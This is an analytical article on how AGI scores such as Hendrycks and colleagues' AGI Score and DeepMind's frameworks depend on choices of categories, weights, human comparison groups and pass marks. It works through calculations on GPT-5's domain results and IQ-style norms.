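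Some mistakes also resemble failures of the abilities in the table. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the altered detail, much as a person might give a habitual response. In 42 cases, the model worked out the right answer step by step but then wrote down a different one. Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of the failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so the difference is not evidence that Anthropic's models are better calibrated.

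The exam does not show that the best models are less reliable than people. The human testers answered 91% of the final original questions correctly on a single try, which is below the best models' results. That figure may be too high, since the team had removed the questions that people found hardest. A person with a 91% chance of being right on every try would have only about a 22% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. People would probably do better than that, because some questions cause more slips than others, but nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated tries.

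Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the error rates do not apply to everyday requests. Still, 16 of the 18 models were released after the team had finished collecting questions, and they made many of the same kinds of mistakes. In one family of spatial questions, 15 models failed the same variant.

The AGI Score does test vision, and GPT-5 lost 6 of the 10 points there. But most of the test's numerical pass marks are percentages of correct answers, so a system that was right 96% of the time would usually pass, and there are no separate points for being right every time.

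### Abilities that people don't have

Human taxonomies also leave out things that only machines can do. For example, a language model can take in text without seeing it. Software divides the text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns them into numbers that the model can process. Burnell and colleagues treat this as a form of perception that people lack, since people read through sight or touch. The model doesn't have to find letters in an image, but it loses some detail. Models' trouble with spelling is one sign of this loss.

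Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. This rule is sensible because it measures understanding regardless of how the system receives the text. But a system can then earn credit for reading even if it can't read text in an image, such as a street sign. Similarly, a system can earn half the points in the AGI Score's induction subtest by solving Raven's puzzles from written descriptions.

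Other machine abilities have no human equivalent. LiDAR, for example, measures distances with pulses of laser light. A human-level definition cannot reasonably require this, because people would fail. There is also no obvious reason to give extra credit for it. If credit for LiDAR could offset an inability to plan, a system could reach 100% without matching human ability. Burnell and colleagues expect later versions of their framework to include abilities that only machines have, which would make it a broader description of AI but a less direct comparison with people.

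Leaving these abilities out makes it harder to predict what a system will do in the world. Davis notes that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing the same job as a person. A system with a low AGI Score could therefore have enormous practical effects.

### A weight of zero

Leaving an ability out of the formula S = Σ wᵢsᵢ has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the system's performance on that ability cannot change the total.

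GPT-5's ten domain scores add up to 570%, an average of 57%. With social cognition as an eleventh equal domain, the average would be 52% if GPT-5 scored zero in it and 61% if it got full marks. If all six abilities in the table became domains, the average could be anywhere from 36% to 73%, a range wider than the 30-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This calculation partly double-counts skills that the ten domains already cover, but it shows how much the average depends on which abilities are included.

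A machine's results on the tested abilities may also be weak evidence about the ones left out. Two systems could both score 57% even though one can negotiate well and finish a month-long project and the other can do neither.

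## How splitting or merging categories changes the score

The AGI Score gives every domain ten points, so an area of ability counts for more when designers divide it into more domains. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics are separate domains and together carry 30 points. If they were merged into one of eight equally weighted domains, they would carry 12.5 points, even if the tests and answers stayed the same.

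In a list of n equally weighted categories, each has a weight of 1/n. An ability that takes up k of them has a weight of k/n, which is k times the weight of an ability that takes up only one.

### Regrouping GPT-5's results

GPT-5's ten domain scores average 57%. To merge general knowledge (90%), reading and writing (100%) and mathematics (100%), take their average, 96.7%, and count it once alongside reasoning, working memory, long-term storage, long-term retrieval, vision, hearing and speed:

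(96.7 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 8 = 47.1

The same method gives these totals for other groupings:

| Change to the ten domains | Categories | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 57 |
| Merge knowledge, literacy and mathematics | 8 | 47 |
| Merge working memory, storage and retrieval | 8 | 65 |
| Merge storage and retrieval only | 9 | 61 |
| Use the four headings on the project page | 4 | 53.5 |
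| Use Woodcock's three headings | 3 | 58 |

Merging domains lowers the total if their average is above the overall average, and raises it if their average is below.

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues has four headings: acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. The most natural reading puts knowledge, literacy and mathematics under the first, vision and hearing under the second, reasoning and the three memory domains under the third, and speed under the last. The four averages are then 96.7%, 50%, 37.5% and 30%. If the headings counted equally, the total would be about 54%, and speed alone would make up a quarter of the weight. Long-term memory could also go under acquired knowledge, since it holds what people have learned, and the total would then be about 50%.

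The test author Richard Woodcock also favoured broad headings: acquired knowledge, thinking abilities (reasoning, vision, hearing and long-term memory) and cognitive efficiency (working memory and speed). Scoring GPT-5 under these three headings gives almost the same total as the original ten domains, but only by coincidence.

Merging knowledge, literacy and mathematics has good precedents. Carroll's taxonomy has no separate broad ability for literacy or mathematics, and Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy has no faculty for any of the three. One argument for keeping them separate is that GPT-4 scored 80% in knowledge, 60% in literacy and 40% in mathematics, so AI systems have not always progressed equally in all three.

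The case for keeping the memory domains separate is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI systems usually make up for missing long-term storage by holding very long inputs in working memory, which takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If memory were a single domain, a good working memory score could partly hide the lack of storage. This supports reporting storage separately, but it does not settle whether memory as a whole should carry 30 points.

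### When two systems change places

A system that scored 55% in every domain would total 55% under any grouping of the domains. With ten domains, it would trail GPT-5 by two points. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted as one domain, it would lead by eight. It would also lead narrowly under the four headings on the project page.

Regrouping can reverse the ranking of two systems only if each beats the other in at least one domain, which is likely when two companies' models have similar overall scores. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it scores higher under any grouping, but the size of its lead varies. The lead is 30 points with the original domains, 28 if knowledge, literacy and mathematics merge, and 36 if the three memory domains merge.

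Regrouping the domains also cannot change a perfect score of 100, so the categories do not affect whether a system with full marks in every domain counts as AGI. But they can change which systems pass a slightly lower threshold. The forecast by Khoja and Hiscott, for example, was about scores above 95. Suppose a system has full marks in everything except storage, where it scores zero. Merging the three memory domains into one would raise its total from 90 to 95.8, which is enough to pass.

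### How CHC theory has redrawn its categories

Psychologists have moved the boundaries between categories several times. *Giftedness* lists Carroll's eight broad abilities from 1993 as fluid intelligence, crystallised intelligence, memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval and two kinds of speed. Literacy and mathematics became broad abilities when McGrew combined Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's.

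McGrew's 2009 version had 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* divides them into ten main ones and six sensory, motor or specialised ones. Some of the abilities added since Carroll cover new areas, such as smell and touch, and others came from dividing areas his list already covered.

Memory has the most complicated history. Carroll separated retrieval from memory and learning. The 2009 version combined retrieval with long-term storage and kept short-term memory as its own category. Later versions separated storage and retrieval again because evidence suggested that learning efficiency and retrieval fluency were distinct broad abilities, according to *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*. The publisher Riverside Insights uses this split in the latest Woodcock–Johnson, which counts retelling a story as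 storage and a word-retrieval task as retrieval fluency.

*The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* notes that working memory capacity was a narrow ability in Carroll's hierarchy and is now a broad one. It also describes a recent diagram of CHC theory with 17 broad abilities, three of them unconfirmed, and says that leading experts think the evidence may support as many as 20.

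Researchers usually justify splitting a category by comparing two statistical models, one in which a set of tests shares a single factor and one in which the tests divide between two, and checking whether the second fits clearly better. Large samples make even small differences between abilities detectable, which tends to lengthen the list of categories. Practical needs also influence which abilities are listed separately. McGrew describes how Carroll's theory became mixed with Cattell and Horn's through consultations with the Woodcock–Johnson's developers, who wanted a better theoretical basis for testing. A school psychologist has good reason to separate reading from mathematics, because a child may need help with only one.

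None of this evidence concerns how important each ability is. Splitting long-term memory in two would raise its share of an equally weighted nine-domain score from 11% to 20%, even though the split did not make it matter more to anyone's thinking.

Sorting GPT-5's results into the categories of different versions shows how much these revisions matter. The main complication is speed, because the AGI Score combines three CHC abilities into that one domain. GPT-5 earned three of the five points for searching, comparing, reading, writing and arithmetic, which roughly match processing speed. It earned none on the four tests of reaction and decision speed, or on the pointer test, which is closest to psychomotor speed.

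| Categories | Number | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll's broad abilities, 1993 | 8 | 48 |
| McGrew's main broad abilities, 2009 | 10 | 58 |
| AGI Score domains, 2025 | 10 | 57 |
| All CHC broad abilities behind those domains | 13 | 53 |

The first two rows leave out the pointer test. The figure for Carroll counts mathematics as crystallised knowledge, and would be 50 if mathematics counted as fluid reasoning. These are rough conversions, because Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the tests for their own ten domains. But they show that "equal weight for each CHC ability" could produce several different scores. In the 13-category version, speed would make up 23% of the total instead of 10%.

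### Equal chances and equal weights

Philosophers of probability have a similar problem. Under the principle of indifference, you should give possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to think one more likely than another. John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), illustrated the problem with a book of unknown colour. The book is either red or not red, so the probability of red is one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue each have a probability of one half, so the three probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

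Hendrycks and colleagues say they weight the domains equally to favor breadth. A designer could also argue that if nobody knows which abilities matter most, no domain should count for more than another. But the weights this argument produces depend on how the designer divides up the abilities. By the same reasoning, a designer could split them into acquired knowledge and everything else and give each half the weight, in which case GPT-5 would score about 68.

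Keynes proposed applying the principle of indifference only to options that cannot be divided into further options of the same kind. "Not red" doesn't qualify because it covers many colours. A die's six faces are an obvious place to stop dividing, and its symmetry is a reason to treat them equally. Abilities have no such stopping point. Reading can be divided into recognising words and understanding passages, and understanding passages can be divided further.

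The parallel with probabilities is limited because AGI scores of 47 and 57 don't contradict each other the way probabilities that add up to more than 1 do, as long as readers understand that the scores average different things. It is a mistake to treat either score as the distance to general intelligence.

Statisticians face the same issue when they build composite indicators, which combine several measurements into one index. The United Nations' Human Development Index gives health, education and income equal weight. Education has two indicators, the years of schooling that adults have had and the years that children can expect, while health and income have one each. If the four indicators had equal weight, education would count for half of the index rather than a third.

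The standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that equal weights for indicators can produce unequal weights for the broader dimensions, and that two closely correlated indicators can count the same thing twice. It recommends checking for overlap and testing how much the results change under other reasonable choices.

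### Fixing weights below the level of categories

One remedy is to weight each test directly and use categories only as headings. If planning is worth 1 point and speech recognition is worth 4, moving either to another domain leaves the total unchanged. The AGI Score already lists points for every subtest, but Hendrycks and colleagues set them so that each domain totals ten. For this remedy to work, they would have to justify each subtest's weight independently of its domain.

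A simple option is to weight the 47 subtests equally, which gives GPT-5 an average of 54%. Speed would then make up 21% of the total because it has ten subtests, and long-term retrieval only 4% because it has two. The score would also depend on how the subtests themselves are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each of the three storage subtests into three smaller tasks, such as remembering a story or a film. Counting those nine tasks separately would lower GPT-5's average to 48%.

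Weighting the narrow abilities in CHC theory equally is no better. *Intelligence across humans and machines* describes a version with three narrow abilities under fluid intelligence, two under quantitative knowledge, and seven each under crystallised intelligence and specialised knowledge. Equal weighting assumes that lip-reading matters as much as induction. It also gives more weight to areas with more listed abilities, even though the number listed partly reflects how many tests psychologists wrote for each area.

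### Discounting overlap

Another approach keeps the categories but gives less weight to those that overlap. A simple rule is:

wᵢ ∝ 1 / Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the overlap between categories i and j, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and each category has an overlap of 1 with itself. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a designer lists the same ability twice and it overlaps with no other category, each copy gets half the weight, so the ability's total weight stays the same.

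Suppose that knowledge, literacy and mathematics overlap with one another by 0.5 and that no other domains overlap. Each of the three then gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and each of the other seven gets a weight of 1. GPT-5's total is (0.5 × 290 + 280) / 8.5 = 50, which is between the 57 it gets when the three count as fully separate domains and the 47 it gets when they count as one.

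The rule requires a measure of overlap, and correlations between people's scores are a doubtful choice for machines. Memory storage and retrieval are so closely related in people that CHC theory treated them as one ability for years, but GPT-5 scored zero in storage and 40% in retrieval. The rule also depends on correlated abilities being partly redundant. People who read well usually write well, but a system that can only read can't draft letters.

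Some of the overlap in the AGI Score comes from the format of the tests. At least 16 points involve images: all 10 for vision, 4 for visual working memory and 2 for induction. To discount this overlap, a designer would have to decide whether a visual puzzle mainly tests reasoning or sight.

### Reporting a range

Designers could also calculate the total under several groupings and publish the lowest and highest results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* does something similar when it reduces GPT-5's results to fluid and crystallised ability and compares them with a human baseline. Its main version, which leaves out vision and hearing, puts GPT-5 at 54% of the baseline. Adding them to either side changes this only slightly, to 52% or 55%. The choice about memory matters far more. Moving long-term storage and retrieval from the crystallised side to the fluid side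 raises the figure to 66%, and dropping them raises it to 72%.

The groupings in the first table above give GPT-5 an AGI Score between 47 and 65. The imaginary system with 55% in every domain scores 55 under every grouping, so a wide range also gives readers some warning that a profile is jagged.

The range of possible scores depends on which groupings are included. Ten domains can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, and if each group has equal weight, GPT-5 would score anywhere from 32 to 82.5. The lowest score comes from giving long-term storage half the total weight and splitting the rest among the other nine domains. Hardly anyone would defend that grouping, but people could reasonably disagree about many less extreme ones. Designers would have less room to choose a flattering range if they published their groupings before testing a system.

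## A well-educated adult or the whole population as the yardstick

Once the designers of a score have chosen its categories, they have to decide how well a system must do in each one to earn full marks. The AGI Score, DeepMind's Cognitive Framework and an earlier DeepMind proposal called Levels of AGI all set this standard by comparison with people. They differ on which people to use and on whether a system has to match them at everything.

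### Pass marks and percentiles

A driving test is criterion-referenced. The examiner checks whether a learner can do certain things, such as stop safely, and everyone who can do them passes. An IQ test is norm-referenced. The publisher first gives it to a large sample of people, called the norm group, and then reports each new result as a position within that group:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − group average) / group standard deviation

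IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve, so each score corresponds to a percentile, the share of people who score lower. An IQ of 100 is at the 50th percentile, 115 at the 84th, 130 at the 98th and 145 at the 99.9th. If everyone became twice as good at the test, the average IQ on new norms would still be 100.

The AGI Score is mostly criterion-referenced, but Hendrycks and colleagues based its pass marks on very different levels of human performance:

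- For each of the six fluency points, a system has to match a typical well-educated adult. One task is to list words that rhyme with "tone" for 60 seconds.
- The writing points require 4 out of 6 on the essays in the GRE, an exam for applicants to American graduate schools.
- Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile of the population.
- A top grade in an Advanced Placement exam often means the 80th percentile or higher, and that is among students who chose to take the exam.
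- One of the two algebra points covers problems at the level of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The other covers problems from state and national competitions.
- In one long-term storage test, the system sees 10 to 20 words and has to recall at least 90% of them after two days' worth of other experiences.

A typical graduate has about an even chance of passing the rhyming test and probably very little chance of passing the word list test. That is consistent with a definition that requires mastery of every ability it lists, but it makes the standard hard to check. Researchers can't recruit a sample of people who meet the definition to see whether the pass marks are reasonable, because they would need the pass marks to decide who belongs in the sample.

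### Three comparison groups

Burnell and colleagues propose a group that researchers could recruit, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to an American high-school diploma). They want a wide range of people whose abilities have had time to develop through schooling.

Leaving out adults without a high-school diploma makes little difference in the United States. According to census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024), 9% of Americans aged 25 and over had no diploma in 2022, and 37% had at least a bachelor's degree. Even if the 9% were the lowest scorers on a test, the median scorer among the rest would be only at the 54.5th percentile of all adults. Limiting the sample to college graduates could matter much more. If they were the top 37% of scorers, their median would be at about the 81st percentile. The real figure would be lower, since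 education doesn't sort people perfectly by ability. DeepMind's rule would exclude many more people in countries where fewer adults finish secondary school.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, chose a group that changes with the task. They compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English only against people who are literate and fluent in English. Above the lowest level, "Emerging", which means roughly matching an unskilled person, there are four others:

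- "Competent" is at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- "Expert" is at least the 90th.
- "Exceptional", formerly "Virtuoso", is at least the 99th.
- "Superhuman" means outperforming everyone.

Comparing a system with the median practitioner is sensible for someone deciding whether to hire a translator or use a machine. But it sets a much higher standard for rare skills. If 5% of adults could play the violin, the median violinist would play better than 97.5% of all adults. A person may have a few such skills, but nobody is as good as the median practitioner at violin, tax law, welding design and several hundred other things. A system that reached "Competent" across that range would be far more versatile than any person.

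| | Compared with | Result | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | A "highly proficient" adult, through separate pass marks | Points out of 100 | Everything, for a score of 100 |
| DeepMind's framework (2026) | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Ten percentiles | No required number of faculties |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Adults with the relevant skill | One of five levels above "No AI" | Most tasks |

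### Above the median in everything

Being better than the median person at ten abilities is a more demanding definition of "human-level" than it sounds. Half of all people are above the median in any one ability, but if the ten abilities were independent of one another, only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, would be above the median in all of them.

The positive manifold rules out independence, so suppose instead that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. A simple model that produces this pattern is:

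Xᵢ = √0.5 × G + √0.5 × Eᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's score in ability i, G is a part common to all ten abilities, and Eᵢ is a part specific to ability i. G and the ten Eᵢ are independent, and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. G accounts for half the variance of every ability, so the correlation between any two abilities is 0.5.

The median of each ability is zero, so a person is above it when G + Eᵢ is greater than zero, which means Eᵢ is greater than −G. To be above the median in all ten abilities, the person needs every Eᵢ to be greater than −G. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, −G follows the same curve as each Eᵢ. These eleven numbers are drawn independently, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that −G is the smallest, and the person is therefore above the median in everything, is 1 in 11.

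By the same reasoning, −G is equally likely to take any place in the order from smallest to largest. A person is therefore equally likely to be above the median in none of the ten abilities, in one, in two and so on up to ten. This gives the share of people who would meet less demanding standards:

| Above the median in | Share of people |
|---|---|
| All ten abilities | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| At least nine | 2 in 11 (18%) |
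| At least six | 5 in 11 (45%) |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a higher one would raise these shares. But even if all ten abilities were perfectly correlated, only half of people would be above the median in all of them. At a correlation of 0.5, about 1 person in 600 would be above the 90th percentile in all ten abilities, and about 1 in 100,000 would be above the 99th.

A machine can therefore fall short of "human-level" in this sense and still be as well-rounded as most people. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median in one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations. In the model above, 10 out of 11 people fall below the median in at least one faculty. They may well have such weaknesses, since most people struggle with something, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

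Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a given level of performance on most tasks. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. They don't specify the number, although the table shows how much depends on it.

Some people think most humans should meet the standard for AGI. A post on the forum LessWrong is titled *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*. One commenter replied that a definition is bad if it includes most humans, because most people can't do the things that make humanity's achievements interesting.

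The two sides want the definition for different purposes. If the question is whether a machine has general intelligence at all, failing a test that most people also fail is weak evidence that it doesn't, though passing is strong evidence that it does. If the question is whether machines could do original science or run a company, how a median adult performs is much less relevant. An AGI Score of 100 works best as a sufficient condition for general intelligence, and a score below 100 leaves the question open.

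### AI models on an intelligence test

The best-known attempt to compare AI models with population norms used the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which psychologists give to adults one at a time. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave parts of it to ten models. They turned the questions into written prompts, with images where necessary, and two clinical psychologists marked the answers. These are the results for four of the models, on the IQ scale with percentiles in brackets:

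| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 89 (23rd) | 95 (37th) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82nd) | 139 (99.5th) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7th) | 150 (above 99.9) | 58 (0.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9th) | 145 (99.9th) | 81 (10th) |

Perceptual reasoning tests are visual puzzles, such as completing a pattern or finding what is missing from a picture. The researchers couldn't calculate a full IQ for any model, because that requires tests of processing speed and they saw no way to give these to a machine fairly.

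The models are now obsolete, but their results show some general problems with human norms. One is that a test can have too low a ceiling. The longest sequence in the digit-repetition test has nine digits, and 17.5% of people in their late twenties can repeat it. All ten models did too, including even Gemini Nano, which got none of the questions that required sorting letters and numbers. The test can't show whether a model could have repeated 20 digits or 2,000.

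Scores also have a floor, so a model could improve considerably on a test before its score changed. All six models that took the missing-detail test scored 1, at the 0.1th percentile. Other visual scores did change between model generations. Claude 3 Opus was at or below the 0.1th percentile in balancing pictures of scales, and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the 50th.

Even if the tests measure the same abilities in machines, the comparison was uneven. A person hears the digits once and has to remember them, while a model still has them in its input when it answers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the models an advantage. Other details put the models at a disadvantage. For example, the researchers kept instructions such as "Listen", and some models replied that they were text-based and couldn't hear.

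The Wechsler scale has separate norms for each age group, but a machine has no age. The researchers used the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Reasoning with unfamiliar patterns declines in later life, so the same answers to the visual puzzles would have ranked at a higher percentile among people in their seventies.

A follow-up in May 2026 repeated the Wechsler results for six of these models but didn't give that test to any newer ones. Instead, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, wrote a harder test with 428 questions. Its sequences of digits and letters run to 1,600 items. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini models:

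| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a sequence of digits | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing scales, described in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Balancing scales, shown as pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing visual patterns | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash already had the top Wechsler score for repeating digits, so the harder test showed progress that human norms would have missed. But that test compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with the older model rather than with people, so the results can't show what share of the population Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat.

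The paper emphasises a sharp divide between verbal and visual reasoning. But its figures show that by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap had closed on the scales problems, and scores had also improved on the visual tests where models still lagged. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect their test to stop distinguishing between future models and recommend updating it regularly.

### Norms from another time or place

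Human norms also go out of date. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans' performance on IQ tests had risen by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Similar gains in many other countries became known as the Flynn effect, although they have since slowed or reversed in some places, including Norway. Test publishers therefore periodically test a new sample and set its average score to 100.

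The fourth edition of the Wechsler scale came out in 2008. If performance had kept rising by 3 points a decade, anyone who took that edition in 2024 would have scored about 5 points too high. This would make no practical difference to a model at 150 or 50. But a model that scored 100 on the old norms would score 95 on new ones, and would fall from the 50th percentile to the 37th. A few points could therefore decide whether a model met a standard of "above the median in every ability".

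The norm group's country and language matter for similar reasons. One example of a Wechsler general knowledge question is who the first president of the United States was. Most American adults can answer that easily, but a well-educated Indonesian might not know. The AGI Score has three points for English usage, and one of its popular culture questions is whether most people "in the country" have heard a piece of music, but the country isn't named. An educated adult from elsewhere could lose these points without being less intelligent.

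DeepMind's framework has a better rule for language. A system has to master at least one language to show reading comprehension, and any additional languages count as knowledge. This treats a person who reads only Korean the same as one who reads only English. But Burnell and colleagues don't specify which population their sample should represent. A sample of Americans and a sample of the world's adults would give different percentiles, especially for knowledge.

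### The quality of human baselines

Many AI benchmarks report a human baseline, the result of a group of people on the same questions. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 of these baselines in 2025 and argued that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support many claims of "superhuman" performance. They published a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines.

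Size is the easiest problem to quantify. If a system outperforms a share p of a random sample of N people, the standard error of that share is approximately:

√(p(1 − p) / N)

If a system scores at the median of a 100-person sample, the standard error of its percentile is 5 percentage points, so its true percentile is plausibly anywhere from the 40th to the 60th. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to about the 47th to the 53rd. At the 99th percentile of a 100-person sample, the result depends on a single person. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

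A larger sample doesn't help if the people worked under different conditions from the machine. DeepMind's protocol requires giving both the same tools, but someone still has to choose which tools to allow. Morris and colleagues, for example, would compare a self-driving car with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

A human baseline also depends on how hard the test-takers try. People paid a few cents per question may rush, which lowers the baseline and makes the machine look better. A panel of specialists raises it. A phrase like "human-level" can refer to either group, so readers need to know who took the test, how many there were and what incentive they had to do well.

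Human baselines directly affect the AGI Score because some of its pass marks come from them. For example, the two pass marks for theory of mind are the human scores on their respective benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report any person's results on the full set of tests, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would score or whether anyone would reach 100.

### How the standard changes the weights

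A pass mark affects how much a domain counts, even when its official weight stays the same. Suppose a domain score rises in proportion to the system's raw result, xᵢ, until it reaches the standard for full marks, cᵢ:

sᵢ = 100 × xᵢ / cᵢ, up to a maximum of 100

Below the standard, each extra raw point adds 100 × wᵢ / cᵢ to the total, so lowering the standard makes each raw point worth more. Once a system reaches the standard, further improvement in that domain adds nothing, and the system gets the same domain score as anyone else who has reached it.

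Two imaginary systems show both effects. System A has raw scores of 60 in mathematics and 30 in vision, while system B has 40 and 45. The domains have equal weight, and the standard for vision is always 100.

| Standard for mathematics | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 42.5 | A, by 2.5 |
| 60 | 65 | 56 | A, by 9 |
| 40 | 65 | 72.5 | B, by 7.5 |

If the systems' answers and the weights stay the same, lowering the standard to 60 increases A's lead, because its advantage in mathematics counts for more. Lowering it to 40 gives both systems full marks in mathematics, so they differ only in vision, and B wins.

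This has already happened in the AGI Score, where GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. A better model can outscore it only on the other 80 points. Long-term storage makes up an eighth of those points, compared with a tenth of the full score.

Percentiles have a similar effect without a pass mark. Moving from an IQ of 100 to 115 adds 34 percentile points, but moving from 130 to 145 adds only about 2. An average of percentiles therefore gives far more weight to progress near the human median than to progress at either extreme, while an average of IQ points counts both improvements equally.

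The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Wechsler results depends on the averaging method. Claude leads by about 7 points on the IQ scale and by about 3 percentile points. If each area counts as a pass or a fail at the human median, the models tie, with two passes out of three each. Psychologists don't calculate IQ like this, but the AGI Score combines its domains in much the same way.

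## Equal weights, g-loadings and predictive validity

Psychologists have two well-developed alternatives to the AGI Score's equal weights, both based on data about people. One gives more weight to abilities that correlate strongly with *g*, the general factor. The other gives more weight to abilities that predict an outcome, such as success at school. The choice of weights usually makes little difference when psychologists rank a group of people, but it can considerably change the total for a single AI system that is much stronger in some abilities than in others.

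### Three ways to set the weights

Equal weighting needs only the number of domains, k:

wᵢ = 1/k

The Wechsler tests weight their subtests equally. In the fourth edition of the adult test, the full-scale IQ comes from the sum of ten subtest scores. Three of those subtests measure verbal comprehension, three perceptual reasoning, two working memory and two speed, so the four areas carry 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of the weight.

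The simplest kind of *g*-weighting makes each weight proportional to the *g*-loading, λᵢ:

wᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

A more refined version, the regression factor score, estimates a person's standing on *g* as accurately as possible. If the tests have nothing in common except *g*, the formula is:

wᵢ ∝ λᵢ / (1 − λᵢ²)

The denominator is the share of a test's variation that *g* does not explain, so tests that measure little besides *g* get extra weight. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 get 62% and 38% of the weight under the simple formula, but 77% and 23% under the regression formula. The Woodcock–Johnson III uses *g*-weights to combine seven tests into its overall score, General Intellectual Ability.

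Validity weights start from an outcome that somebody wants to predict. A test's validity, in this sense, is its correlation with that outcome. The best weights are:

w = R⁻¹r

Here r is the list of validities, R is the table of correlations between the tests, and R⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. For two tests, the first weight works out as:

w₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose a reasoning test correlates at 0.5 with later exam results, a memory test correlates at 0.4, and the two tests correlate at 0.5 with each other. The weights are then 0.4 for reasoning and 0.2 for memory. Reasoning counts twice as much, although its validity is only slightly higher, because the reasoning score already captures much of what the memory test could predict.

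The Woodcock–Johnson III applies weights of this kind to the same seven tests to predict a pupil's achievement in a particular subject. The US Army uses such weights to combine subtests of the ASVAB, the test battery that American recruits take, into scores for different groups of jobs.

### The case for each method in AI

The best argument for equal weights is that nobody can yet measure what an AGI score is supposed to capture. The psychologist Robyn Dawes discussed a similar problem in graduate admissions in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A department might want to admit the students who will have the most fulfilling careers, but it has no precise measure of that and would have to wait 20 years to apply one. It does know that higher test scores, better grades and stronger letters of recommendation are all good signs, so Dawes proposed putting them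 on a common scale and adding them up. Similarly, a designer of an AGI score can be fairly sure that better memory and better reasoning are both signs of greater general ability, without knowing how much each should count.

Supporters of *g*-weights can reply that a score for general intelligence should depend most on the abilities that best indicate it. A person's reasoning predicts how they will do on other mental tasks better than their skill at judging melodies does. If the same is true of machines, equal weights give too much credit for specialised skills.

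Validity weights have the advantage of being testable. If a designer says that a score predicts how well AI systems will do as research assistants, other people can try the systems in that job and compare their performance with their scores. An equally weighted total comes with no such prediction, so no result could show that its weights were wrong.

But estimating validity weights takes a lot of data. Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor before using validity weights instead of equal weights. Ten domains would therefore require results from 150 to 200 AI systems, preferably unrelated ones, but only GPT-4 and GPT-5 have published scores in all ten. Designers could borrow weights from studies of people or look for larger sets of model results on other tests.

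### Why weights hardly matter for ranking people

In the exam example, the total correlates with the results at 0.53 under the ideal weights and 0.52 under equal weights, so a designer who used equal weights would lose almost no predictive accuracy.

Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that if a test battery has enough positively correlated components, almost any positive weights will rank people in nearly the same order. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much predictive accuracy equal weights lose. He considered independent predictors whose ideal weights could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced every weight with 0.5. The expected loss for each predictor is the average squared error in its weight. Wainer gave this as 1/96 of the variance in the outcome, but he forgot to divide by the width of the interval, and the correct figure is 1/48. With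 three predictors, the ideal weights would explain about 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights would lose about 6 percentage points of that. Wainer's conclusion that equal weights lose little accuracy still holds after the correction.

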